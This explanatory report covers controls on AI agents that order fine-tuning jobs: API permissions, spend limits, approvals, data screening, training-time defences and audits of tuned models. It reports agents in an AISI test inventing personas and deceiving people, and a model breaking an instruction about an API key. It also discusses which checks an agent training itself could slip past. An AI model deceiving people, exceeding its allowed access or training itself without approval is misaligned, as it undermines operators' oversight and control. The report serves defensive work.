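AISI had made the conditions unusually permissive by switching off the developers' filters against hacking and not telling the agents to avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

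For a fine-tuning provider, the incident is better evidence of what agents may try than of which checks they can pass. AISI's account describes invented online personas, not forged documents or fraudulent payments. A provider that asks only for contact details shouldn't assume that a person opened the account. A provider that inspects a physical ID has less reason to worry about sign-ups, but someone or something other than the person who opened the account may still use it later.

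### What the operator's key allows

An agent working for a company normally uses an API key from the company's account. On OpenAI's platform, that key can probably start fine-tuning jobs unless someone has changed the settings. Fine-tuning and sending requests to a model are separate permissions, but ordinary project members have both by default. New keys also have full permissions by default, according to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*.

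An operator can create a custom role that allows ordinary requests but not fine-tuning, or restrict the key itself. A key can do only what both its own settings and its owner's role in the project allow. But OpenAI combines the permissions from all of a person's roles, so the custom role doesn't restrict someone who also keeps the standard one. Changes can take up to 30 minutes to apply.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, so it would be a natural choice for an agent. Its key is harder to restrict, though, because OpenAI's form for creating keys doesn't show the permission controls for these accounts. The operator can instead give the agent a restricted key that belongs to a member of staff, or at least test what a service-account key can do before handing it over.

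Microsoft Foundry has roles too, but they apply only to software that signs in through Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID. Microsoft recommends Entra ID because an API key gives full access without role restrictions. If an operator assigns an agent a limited role but also gives it a key, the agent can bypass the role's limits. A limited role should also exclude permission to read the account's keys, but Microsoft's sample role for staff who only build agents includes that permission.

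Amazon also separates using a model from training one. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* lists creating a customisation job as a separate action, so an operator can allow an agent to call models without allowing it to train them. AWS's *Create a service role for model customization* explains that Bedrock reads training files through a service role, a set of permissions that the customer can define. If the agent does need to train models, the operator could limit the data by restricting that role to a folder where only people can place files.

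A company with many AWS accounts can also set rules that cover all of them. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes one policy that blocks every model outside an approved list and another that prevents users from creating or using Bedrock API keys. The second policy would help with the problem Microsoft describes, where a key works outside the normal system of roles.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* describes a custom role that contains only the permission to request answers from a model. An agent with only that role couldn't start a tuning job.

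These settings are more dependable than an instruction to the agent, such as the rule about the OpenAI key that GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke in PostTrainBench. The test needed that key to call a model, so blocking those calls would have stopped the test from working. Fine-tuning is easier to control because ordering a job is a different kind of request from calling a model, so the operator can block fine-tuning jobs and still allow model calls.

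### Spending limits

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls that an operator can apply to a whole organisation or to a single project. A spend alert sends a notification when monthly spending reaches a chosen amount, but requests continue. A hard limit makes further requests fail until the next month begins or someone raises the limit. Enforcement isn't instantaneous, so spending can slightly exceed the limit.

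The operator has to turn on the hard limit, because entering a monthly amount doesn't enforce that amount. An older forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, describes a time when project budgets only sent alerts. Anyone who set a budget then should check whether it now blocks anything.

A hard limit also applies to all the traffic it covers, regardless of purpose, so a limit low enough to prevent one cheap fine-tuning job would stop the agent's ordinary work as well.

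### Approval of the job and of the new model

Some services and tutorials have the agent ask a person before it trains anything. On skills.sh, a directory of instructions for coding agents, the instructions for tuning models on Google Cloud require the agent to confirm the project and region with its user. This settles where the job runs and which project is billed, but not whether the training data is suitable. Like the approval steps in Hugging Face's tutorial and Fireworks AI's instructions, this check relies on the agent to ask.

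An operator can remove that reliance by not giving the agent permission to fine-tune. The agent writes a data file and a proposed configuration, and a separate program holds them until a person has reviewed the data and the estimated cost. That program then submits the job with its own key, which the agent can't read. This works even if the provider doesn't offer an approval feature.

An operator can easily approve each job if the agent proposes one a month, but this would be impractical for a system such as Pioneer Agent, which trains and tests repeatedly to find a good model. The operator could instead approve a series of jobs in advance, with a fixed base model, a maximum number of attempts and an expiry date.

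An operator can require a second approval after training, before the new model replaces the running one. OpenAI's *Admin APIs* lets an operator restrict a project to a list of models, which can include tuned ones. The project couldn't use a newly tuned model until someone with an admin key added it to the list. OpenAI also offers a list of blocked models, but this would be little help here because an operator can't block a model before it exists.

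The operator can also train in one project and run the agent in another. OpenAI's *Checkpoints* shows that permission to use a tuned model belongs to a particular project. Sharing the model with another project requires an admin key, according to a copy of OpenAI's API specification published by AprovanLabs. An agent that can train but has no admin key could therefore produce a new model but not share it with the project where the agent serves customers.

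Microsoft comes closest to building this second approval into its standard roles. People with the Foundry User role can train a model, but only owners can deploy it. An operator could give an agent the Foundry User role and keep the owner role for a person, provided the agent signs in through Entra ID.

Separate approval of the fine-tuned model is useful even when the operator wanted the training, because the training can still weaken the model's refusals. The pause before deployment gives the operator a chance to check for this.

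### A $9 job on a $500 budget

Suppose the customer-service agent runs on GPT-4.1, and its operator still qualifies for OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The agent's project has a hard limit of $500 a month and an alert at $400. In the first 20 days of the month, the agent has spent $310 on ordinary requests, an average of $15.50 a day.

It then writes 300 examples of 400 tokens each and orders a job that passes through them three times, for a total of 360,000 training tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the job costs $9. Spending for the month rises to $319, well below both thresholds. If ordinary spending continues at the same rate, the alert will arrive about 14 hours sooner, and the project will end a 30-day month at $474 instead of $465.

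| Control | Effect on the job | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation verification | None, because the account has already passed | Nothing |
| Alert at $400 | None | Several days later, that monthly spending has reached $400 |
| Hard limit of $500 | None | Nothing |
| Usage page and list of jobs | None | The cost and the job, if someone looks |
| Key without fine-tuning permission | OpenAI refuses it | That the agent tried, if the operator logs its errors |
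| Approval through a separate program | It waits for a person | The data and estimated cost, before training |
| List of allowed models | Training goes ahead, but the agent can't use the result in its project | That the agent tried to use a new model, if the operator logs its errors |

Only the missing permission and the separate approval prevent the training. The list of allowed models prevents the agent from switching to the fine-tuned model, which may be enough if the operator is mainly concerned with what customers encounter. The hard limit would take effect only if the agent ordered four such jobs, bringing the month's total to $501. OpenAI would then start refusing the project's requests on the last day of the month, including those that serve customers.

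Spending controls work much better if the operator allows fine-tuning only in a separate project. If that project had an alert at $1 and a hard limit of $30, the first $9 job would trigger the alert. A fourth job could still start, because the first three would total $27. It would bring spending to $36, and OpenAI would then refuse a fifth until the next month.

These settings apply only to the operator's OpenAI account. An agent with a payment card and unrestricted internet access could try to open an account with another provider, where the operator has set no permissions. The operator can reduce this risk by limiting which websites the agent can reach and what it can pay for. After its own incident, AISI decided that its staff must justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

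### Labelling requests that come from agents

A fine-tuning provider could apply special rules to agents' jobs if it could recognise them. One proposal is an agent identifier, a label on each request showing that an AI agent sent it. The label might also name the model the agent runs on and the operator responsible. The provider could then require a person to approve any labelled job, or refuse jobs in which an agent orders training of its own model.

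An objection to the label is that almost all API traffic is automated anyway. A company may retrain a model every night with a script that no person watches. If the label means only that software sent the request, it would apply to nearly every job and give the provider very little information. Agents are also hard to distinguish from scripts, since a person might ask a coding agent to write a script and then leave the script running for months.

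One reply is that the label could record who authorised the job and within what limits, rather than whether software sent the request. The nightly script repeats a person's choice of data source, base model and schedule, whereas an agent may have made those choices itself an hour ago. An authorisation signed by the operator, with a named base model, a maximum cost and an expiry date, would distinguish these cases even though a program sends both requests.

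An identifier could also show a provider that an agent may be training a copy of itself, which the provider can't easily see at present. If an agent that runs on GPT-4.1 orders a job on GPT-4.1, the request names the base model but not the model that wrote the request. An identifier that included both names would show that they match. It would be less useful for spotting an agent that is training a different model as its successor, because many agents train other models for ordinary reasons.

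An agent acting without permission has little reason to label itself, so the operator's software or the company hosting the agent's model would have to attach the label in a way the agent couldn't remove or change. Even then, the provider could infer nothing from a missing label unless it refused unlabelled jobs, which would force every customer who trains models with a simple script to add one.

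Some of the technology needed for these checks already exists. OpenAI lets an automated workflow on GitHub, a site where programmers store and run code, obtain temporary access without a permanent API key. GitHub issues a signed token for the workflow, and OpenAI checks the signature, the issuer and other details before it grants access. OpenAI can then tell which workflow sent the request, but not whether a language model or a fixed script chose to send it.

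Identifiers therefore seem more useful to operators than to providers, at least for now. An operator knows which of its programs are agents and can give each one separate credentials with separate permissions. A provider could learn little from a label until many customers adopted the same one.

### Whether an agent has ordered training unasked

People asked for the training in SEAL, PostTrainBench, Pioneer Agent and the Inkling demonstration, so none of these is an example of an agent commissioning its own fine-tuning without being asked.

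AISI's incident comes closer in one respect, because the agents created accounts and deceived people without instructions to do either. But AISI doesn't describe them ordering training. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported in December 2025 that AISI did not yet have evidence of models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate. That finding predates the incident by more than seven months and concerns models copying themselves, not paying a company to train them.

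A fine-tuning job nobody requested could also go unnoticed more easily than the actions AISI found. AISI's security team investigated because it saw unusual data leaving a test system. A small job on the operator's own account would send an ordinary file to a provider the company already uses and add a few dollars to the bill. To find out whether an agent had ordered such a job, the operator would have to compare the account's list of fine-tuning jobs with a record of the jobs that people approved.

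## Screening the training data and protecting the training run

A provider can learn little from a valid API key about who wanted a fine-tuning job, but it can read the uploaded training data. Some providers use data moderation, which automatically screens the examples for forbidden content, and refuse a job if they find too much. This works best against an agent that uploads violent or hateful text, but an agent trying to get better at its work has no reason to upload such text.

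### What providers say they check

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, its fine-tuning service scores training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training starts. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories, though Microsoft's sample message doesn't identify the offending examples. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have configured their own content filters for ordinary use.

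Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails this check, so an operator who watches only the bill won't notice that its agent submitted forbidden material. Microsoft also doesn't store the training data as part of the check. This protects confidential files but leaves less for an investigator to examine, so the operator should keep its own copy of whatever the agent uploads. The page covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, and it's unclear from the page whether the same check applies to GPT-5 or to the open-weight models on Foundry.

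When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* announced that training data would pass through the company's Moderation API, which classifies text, and a second system powered by GPT-4. OpenAI's current guide to supervised fine-tuning describes the tests on the finished model but not the screening of uploads, which customers still encounter. In a forum thread, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, one customer quotes an error message that gives two possible reasons for blocking a file: "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's policies, or an attempt to create model outputs that violate them. The first reason suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few flagged examples, and the second that it also considers what the file would teach the model.

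Amazon runs automated tests on at least some Claude fine-tuning jobs. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error for jobs with material "potentially inconsistent" with Anthropic's licence terms. The error does not include the category of material. AWS advises customers to make sure the data complies with Anthropic's usage policies, and to contact support if the problem continues.

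Google's instructions don't mention a comparable filter. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* covers the format, size and quality of a dataset, and *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists no screening step between choosing a dataset and starting the job. A Google developer reference gives technical reasons for dropping an example, such as too many tokens or an invalid image, but the list ends in "etc.", so Google may screen tuning data in ways these documents don't describe.

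Like OpenAI, Together AI and Fireworks AI receive a complete file, so they could run the same kind of filter. An operator who wants to rely on one should ask the company what its filter covers. A filter on Tinker would have to work during training, because the customer's program sends the data in batches.

### What a filter measures, and how it misfires

OpenAI's free moderation model for developers is an example of this kind of filter. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers*, the model takes text or an image and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. To screen a training file this way, a provider scores each example and sets a limit on the number of flags.

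That decision matters a great deal to honest customers. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000, and the provider rejects any file with a flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting a harmless file of 300 examples is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples, with independent errors, and a single flag rejects the dataset, a harmless dataset of 1,000 examples has a 63% chance of being rejected. The provider can avoid this by tolerating a few flags or flagging only severe content, but some harmful examples will then get through. In practice, errors cluster by subject. A crisis helpline's records mention self-harm constantly, so a filter that misreads one of its conversations will probably misread many.

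Customers on OpenAI's forum describe apparent false alarms. The customer who quoted the error message had run every example through the public Moderation API, which flagged hardly any. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer applied a very strict threshold and found nothing, but OpenAI rejected the file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models after accepting it for GPT-3.5. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a third customer could not get data for a therapy assistant accepted and found no way to appeal.

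In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer reports cutting a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it. The customer's script also removed duplicates and anything that scored above a very low threshold, so OpenAI did not necessarily object to all 105 deleted lines. The remaining 15 were well short of the 50 examples OpenAI recommends starting with.

These complaints come only from people whose jobs failed, so they can't establish a false positive rate, the share of harmless jobs that a check wrongly flags. Readers of the forum also can't check whether the files were harmless. Still, the complaints suggest that OpenAI's check on training files differs from its public moderation model, and that a customer can't reliably predict its result.

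### A file of harmless plans

Suppose an agent schedules deliveries for a furniture shop. To improve its planning, it writes a worked solution for each of 400 past delivery days, with the orders, the size of the van, the road closures and the best route. In one solution, it explains why the driver should take a wardrobe across town before a road closes at noon and leave two chairs for the afternoon. The agent then orders supervised fine-tuning of its own model on these solutions.

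Every example would score close to zero for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, so the file would pass Microsoft's check. That would be the correct result, because the file contains nothing harmful and a human dispatcher could have written and uploaded the same 400 solutions. If the training works, the agent will run on a model that plans better than before.

Data moderation checks whether each example contains forbidden content. It doesn't check who wrote the file, why they wrote it, or what the examples teach together, so it doesn't address self-improvement as such. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the delivery plans contain no forbidden content.

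A provider can't treat a training file as suspicious just because a model wrote it. OpenAI recommends collecting a large model's answers, keeping the good ones and training a smaller model on them. A provider that refused model-written data would turn away customers who followed this advice.

Screening examples one at a time can also miss damaging datasets. Researchers have produced harmful datasets in which no single example triggers a filter, and fine-tuning on even the everyday instructions in Alpaca and Dolly weakened models' safeguards.

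### Reading the dataset as a whole

A provider could give a language model the whole training file, or a large sample of it, and ask what a model trained on it would learn. Some patterns are visible only across many examples, such as the absence of refusals in 300 customer-service conversations, which a program could also detect by counting. The review might also reveal that every piece of code in a file has a security flaw. Training on this kind of data has produced emergent misalignment.

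At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a model could read all 120,000 tokens of the customer-service agent's file described earlier once for 24 cents, compared with $9 for the training.

One-sided data often has an innocent explanation. A security company that trains a model to recognise unsafe code needs a file full of unsafe code. A shop's records may contain no refusals because its customers never asked for anything the shop should refuse. The provider could ask the customer to explain, but that takes staff time, and an agent could write the explanation. If refusals are missing, the provider could instead suggest adding some to the file, which would also help an honest customer.

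Reading the training data also can't reveal some effects, such as subliminal learning. A careful reader of the delivery file would correctly conclude that it teaches route planning.

### Predicting the effect before training

Instead of judging the text, a provider can estimate what it would do to the model. The provider has the weights, so it can calculate each example's gradient, which shows how the example's loss changes as each weight changes. The loss is low when the model finds the example's answer likely. One small training step on an example changes the loss on a separate test example by roughly

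Δℓ(test) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(test) · ∇ℓ(train)

Here ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient and η is the step size. Suppose the test example is a request for help with fraud, followed by a helpful answer. If the gradients for the training example and the test example point in similar directions, the loss on the test example falls, and the model becomes more likely to help with the fraud. A provider could repeat the calculation for many training examples and many harmful requests, and hold back a file if its examples would, on average, make the model more likely to help with those requests.

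*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed version of this formula to argue that ordinary examples barely affect a model's answers to harmful requests, because the two kinds of text are so different. This fits the paper's finding that Llama-2-7B, after unprotected training on 1,000 harmless arithmetic problems, gave harmful answers to only about 2% of malicious prompts. But Qi and colleagues found much more damage after training on everyday instructions, which resemble harmful requests more closely than arithmetic does. The formula also covers only one small training step, and a real job takes many, so a low estimate at the start doesn't guarantee that the finished model will be safe.

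Metagradients, which researchers have used to design data, and measurements of a model's internal activity, which Zhang and colleagues used to explain misalignment, could also help with such predictions. Those uses don't show how often either method would wrongly flag harmless data if a commercial service used it as a filter.

The same calculation could show that the delivery file would make the model better at planning. But customers pay for fine-tuning to make a model better at something, so a provider couldn't reject a job for that reason alone. Prediction is therefore much more useful for finding jobs that would weaken a model's safeguards than for finding agents that are improving themselves.

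### Tracing who or what wrote the data

A training file's provenance is the record of where its data came from, which would include which model or person wrote each example and on whose instructions. A provider that also hosts the agent's model may already hold part of this record. OpenAI stores answers from its Responses API for 30 days by default, and suggests using them as training data. If the delivery agent ran on an OpenAI model and uploaded its solutions within that time, OpenAI could compare the file with the original answers.

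Google already processes some of its logs in a way that would suit a comparison with tuning data. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes how the company monitors a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and responses and turn them into anonymised "shingles". In text matching, a shingle is a short run of consecutive words, and two texts that share many shingles are probably copies or close variants. Google uses the shingles to look for abuse of the model and doesn't mention comparing them with tuning data.

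Such logs are often incomplete. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which AWS wrote for its European cloud, the company keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, except traffic from some customers. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, which would not include delivery plans. AWS also doesn't share the stored text with the models' developers. If an agent writes its training data with a model on Bedrock and trains a different model on Tinker, neither company can compare the text generated on Bedrock with the text uploaded to Tinker.

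Even a perfect match would be little evidence by itself that an agent acted without permission, because the data could look the same if a person had arranged for the model to write it, as in OpenAI's example script for gpt-4.1-mini.

Provenance becomes more useful when the operator vouches for the data, which it could do by including a hash of the data file in the signed authorisation proposed earlier. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. The provider could then confirm that the operator had approved this particular file, without judging whether the contents looked like self-improvement. This would stop an agent from changing the data after a person had reviewed it, as long as the agent couldn't use the operator's signing key.

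An operator can also keep the prompts and scripts that the agent used to write its examples. These records would show whether a temporary instruction was in the agent's context at the time, which might not be clear from the finished file.

### Limiting the damage during training

Training-time protections limit what the model learns from harmful examples that get past the filters. The simplest is to mix in safety examples, such as harmful requests followed by refusals, so that the model is trained to refuse them as well as to do the customer's task. Nguyen and colleagues describe two versions by other researchers. SafeInstr adds the safety examples to the customer's data. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety examples, and penalises large changes to the weights.

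An operator controls the data file, so it can mix in safety examples without the provider's help. The operator of the customer-service agent could require every file to include a few dozen conversations in which the agent refuses to let a caller into someone else's account.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a two-stage method called Antibody. In the first stage, before offering the model to customers, the provider trains it to refuse harmful requests and adjusts its weights so that small changes to them have little effect on the probability the model assigns to harmful answers. Harmful examples in a customer's file then produce only weak updates at first.

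In the second stage, while the customer's job runs, the model compares the answer in each training example with a standard refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

rᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π(yᵣ | xᵢ)]

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

For example i, xᵢ is the request, yᵢ is the answer in the training data, yᵣ is the refusal, and π is the probability the model currently gives to each response. The weight wᵢ sets how much the example contributes to the update, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring examples. Suppose τ is 1 and a batch has two examples. One is an arithmetic problem with a score of 2, because the model is more likely to give the solution than to refuse. The other is a harmful request with a score of −3. The arithmetic problem gets 99.3% of the weight and the harmful request gets 0.7%, whereas ordinary training would weight them equally.

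Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody mainly on Llama-2-7B, with training files in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. They gave each tuned model 699 malicious prompts and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers. The table compares Antibody with Lisa and with Booster, which makes the base model slower to learn from harmful data. The averages cover four tasks, which also include classifying film reviews and news stories.

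| Protection | Arithmetic: harmful answers | Arithmetic: task score | General instructions: harmful answers | General instructions: task score | Average: harmful answers | Average: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% | 39.5% | 61.4% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Lisa | 5.9% | 9.2% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 15.3% | 61.0% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% | 36.9% | 65.2% | 19.0% | 65.2% |
| Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% | 24.2% | 58.1% | 7.0% | 63.5% |

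Antibody had the lowest average rate of harmful answers, but it did much worse on general instructions, where nearly a quarter of its answers were still harmful and Lisa did better. An agent's own training data would often look more like general instructions than like arithmetic or film reviews, so this may be the more relevant result. However, that result comes from a single training run.

Antibody seems to do little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. Its average task score was slightly higher than with no protection. It scored 3.3 points lower on general instructions, but that test had only 105 questions, so chance could explain the difference. The results on files with no harmful examples should matter most to honest customers. On clean arithmetic data, Antibody scored 15.8%, compared with 12.2% without protection and 10.0% for Lisa. In a test where a fifth of the data was harmful,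 using Qwen-2-7B, which is better at arithmetic, Antibody reduced harmful answers from 14.5% to 0.6% and raised the task score from 64.7% to 67.3%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody only on models with nine billion weights or fewer and on training files in which at most a quarter of the examples were harmful. The protection weakened when the training steps were large, so a provider would have to limit the settings customers can choose. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that how well defences work depends on the model and its earlier safety training, and that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks at another. A provider would therefore need to test Antibody on every base model it sells.

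Antibody also detects harm only in requests that the model would tend to refuse. The model would have no reason to refuse a request for ordinary code, even if the code in the answer has a security flaw, so the weighting would probably do little against emergent misalignment. The delivery plans would receive high weights, since planning a route is not something to refuse, and the agent's model would learn from them as usual.

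It isn't clear that any commercial provider uses these protections. Microsoft's page and OpenAI's guide describe checks on the data or the finished model, and neither mentions mixing safety examples into a customer's file or changing how much each example counts. The closest public claim is in Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, which advertises that the company's "fine-tuning technique" preserves the low risk of harmful outputs in the Claude 3 models. The claim doesn't identify the technique, so customers can't tell from it whether the protection works during training or how it would affect their tasks.

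A provider would also have to decide what to tell customers, because someone who pays to train on 400 examples may object if the service gives some of them less weight without notice. On Tinker, where the customer's program controls the training procedure, the provider would have to override part of that procedure to apply such weights.

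## Testing the tuned model and monitoring its use

A data file can damage a model even when no filter could detect anything harmful in it, so OpenAI and Microsoft also test the tuned model's answers for safety before the customer can use the model. But each company tests only for a fixed list of harms.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft test

OpenAI's 13 categories include hate, violence, self-harm, threatening harassment, sexual content, propaganda, sensitive data, and advice that breaks the company's policies. An answer explaining how to shoplift would count as "illicit". The guide doesn't give the pass thresholds. If a model fails, the customer can add training examples to fix the weak categories. An agent could do the same, which would help if ordinary data had accidentally weakened the model's refusals.

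Models tuned on the same data don't always get the same safety evaluation result. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer describes training GPT-4.1 mini on a file of data-analysis questions and step-by-step plans. The first tuned model passed the evaluation, but a later one trained on the same file with the same settings failed. OpenAI replied that it had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

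Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and checks the replies for the same four kinds of harm that it looks for in training data. If the model fails, Microsoft tells the customer which kinds of harm caused the failure and doesn't charge for the training. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", so an investigator couldn't check later whether a model had barely passed.

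Microsoft's four categories don't include fraud or malware, and safeguards against both were among the weaker ones after Qi and colleagues trained models on ordinary data. The customer-service model that had started helping callers get into other people's accounts could therefore pass Microsoft's test. OpenAI's "illicit" category would be more likely to catch it.

### What the tests leave out

Neither list covers greater autonomy. Suppose the furniture shop's delivery agent used to ask before hiring a second van, and its tuned version hires one without asking. The tuned version's answers contain no hate or violence, and it might never take an action in a test that consists only of conversation.

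The tests also don't measure gains in dangerous skill. A model trained on many computer-security exercises might become much better at breaking into systems while still refusing direct requests to do so, and a test that counts harmful answers would not detect the improvement. To measure it, providers would need to give the model difficult tasks and compare its score with the base model's.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's categories also leave out changes in a model's aims. Dubiński and colleagues' student models, for example, learned to cheat at chess from lists of numbers, and cheating at chess fits none of the categories. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well. The operator is better placed to do this than the provider because it knows what the agent was like before training and what the agent is supposed to do.

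### An auditing agent

A more flexible test would adapt to each job. In October 2025, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, described an AI system that inspects a job's data and the resulting model, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Their auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had six tools:

- reading the training data one example at a time
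- getting a summary of the whole file from other models, so that a few bad examples in a long file don't go unnoticed
- sending the same question to the tuned model and the base model and comparing the answers
- running a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the same set Qi and colleagues used
- running that benchmark with the requests adapted to something suspicious in the data, such as an unusual system prompt
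- writing and running Python code

The last three tools on this list depend heavily on the first two. A model that misbehaves only in particular circumstances can look safe on a standard benchmark, and an auditor can often identify those circumstances from the training data.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 models that they had tuned through OpenAI's API. Eight were harmful and covered published attacks, including insecure code, hidden triggers and subliminal learning. All eight had evaded existing defences. The other five were tuned on harmless datasets: Alpaca, a second set of helpful answers, questions about proteins and disease, instructions in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

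The table gives the share of harmful audits that the agent caught at three false positive rates. A provider chooses the rate by setting the risk score at which it flags a job.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
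| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All six tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all the tools, the agent caught the problem in 56.2% of audits of harmful models at a 1% false positive rate, more than twice the share it caught from the data alone. This figure is coarse, because a 1% false positive rate is a single false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models. If the provider tolerates no false alarms, detection falls from 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models to 10.

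The row above it in the table shows the same problem. Without Python, detection at a 1% false positive rate is only 4.2%. Python is unlikely to account for a difference of 52 percentage points. More likely, one or two harmless audits got very high scores and forced the threshold up. At a 5% false positive rate, the difference almost disappears. The 100 harmless audits also cover just five models, so the test provides little evidence of how the agent would treat the variety of jobs that real customers submit.

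Some false alarms had a reasonable basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were incoherent and of little use. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca can weaken a model's refusals. The auditor also took the protein model's training data for false medical information and rated the model as risky, which seems to be a plain mistake. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can also get even a harmless model to misbehave and then blame the fine-tuning.

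The agent detected every kind of attack at least once but was worst at detecting subliminal learning. This gap matters for an overseer because an agent that trains a copy of itself meets the usual condition for passing on traits this way.

Egler and colleagues improved detection by giving the reports of ten audits to another agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate for itself. When the agents could only inspect the data and question both models, this method caught 49.4% of harmful cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

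A single audit with those two tools cost about $1, less than 1% of the study's average job cost of $120. The ten-audit version would cost at least $10, slightly more than the customer-service agent's $9 job. Auditing would be hardest to justify on Tinker, where training on one rewritten document costs well under a cent.

### Ten harmful jobs in ten thousand

Most fine-tuning jobs are harmless, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful, and uses the auditing agent with all its tools. It would catch about 6 of the harmful jobs (10 × 0.562) and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones (9,990 × 0.01). The chance that a flagged job is harmful is

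(10 × 0.562) / (10 × 0.562 + 9,990 × 0.01) ≈ 5.3%

or about 1 in 19. Raising the false positive rate to 5% would hardly help. The provider would still catch about 6 harmful jobs but would flag about 500 harmless ones.

The figure of 100 false alarms is uncertain. One false alarm in 100 audits is consistent with a true rate between about 0.03% and 5.4%, which would mean between 3 and 540 false alarms in this example.

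A provider that automatically refused every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each harmful job it stopped. It could instead hold the flagged models and have staff review them. At 20 minutes each, 106 reviews would take about 35 hours, or a week's work for one person. That seems manageable for a company selling 10,000 jobs, and the reviewers would already have the auditor's evidence. The provider could also ask the customer what the model is for, or release the model with closer monitoring and no option to download it.

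A second audit of the flagged jobs would be cheaper than human review. It would cut the false alarms from 100 to about 1 and still flag about 3 of the 6 harmful jobs if its errors were independent of the first audit's, but they probably aren't. An auditor that mistakes protein data for false medical advice once will probably do so again.

The 4 harmful jobs that the auditor missed would go through, so a clean audit is weak evidence that a given model is safe. Like data moderation, the auditor checks only for harm, so it would probably pass the furniture shop's delivery plans.

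### Newer ways to inspect a tuned model

Several groups published new methods in 2026, but none gives a better detection rate at a comparably low false positive rate.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of a Llama model to have known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks, and trained a single adapter to make each copy describe what it had learned. A provider could attach the adapter to a customer's tuned model and ask the model whether it behaves unusually.

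On nine covertly tuned models, the adapter's reports led to a correct description of the hidden behaviour 57.8% of the time. The system made five guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, so this figure does not measure the same thing as the auditing agent's 56.2%. Shenoy and colleagues also acknowledge a high false positive rate, because the adapter tends to invent behaviours when a model has none of the ones it was trained to report. The adapter would be more useful for investigating a model that already looks suspicious than for screening thousands of models.

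The same adapter did well on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as quietly favouring one country's interests. An investigating agent identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. These behaviours are much closer to changed aims than anything on OpenAI's or Microsoft's list.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, proposed a check called TRACE that never runs the model. It uses only the change in weights, ΔW, which is the tuned model's weights minus the base model's. The provider first trains reference models, some to comply with harmful requests and others to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks. Averaging their weight changes gives a harmful reference, μ_C, and a harmless one, μ_N. TRACE then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the customer's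 model:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

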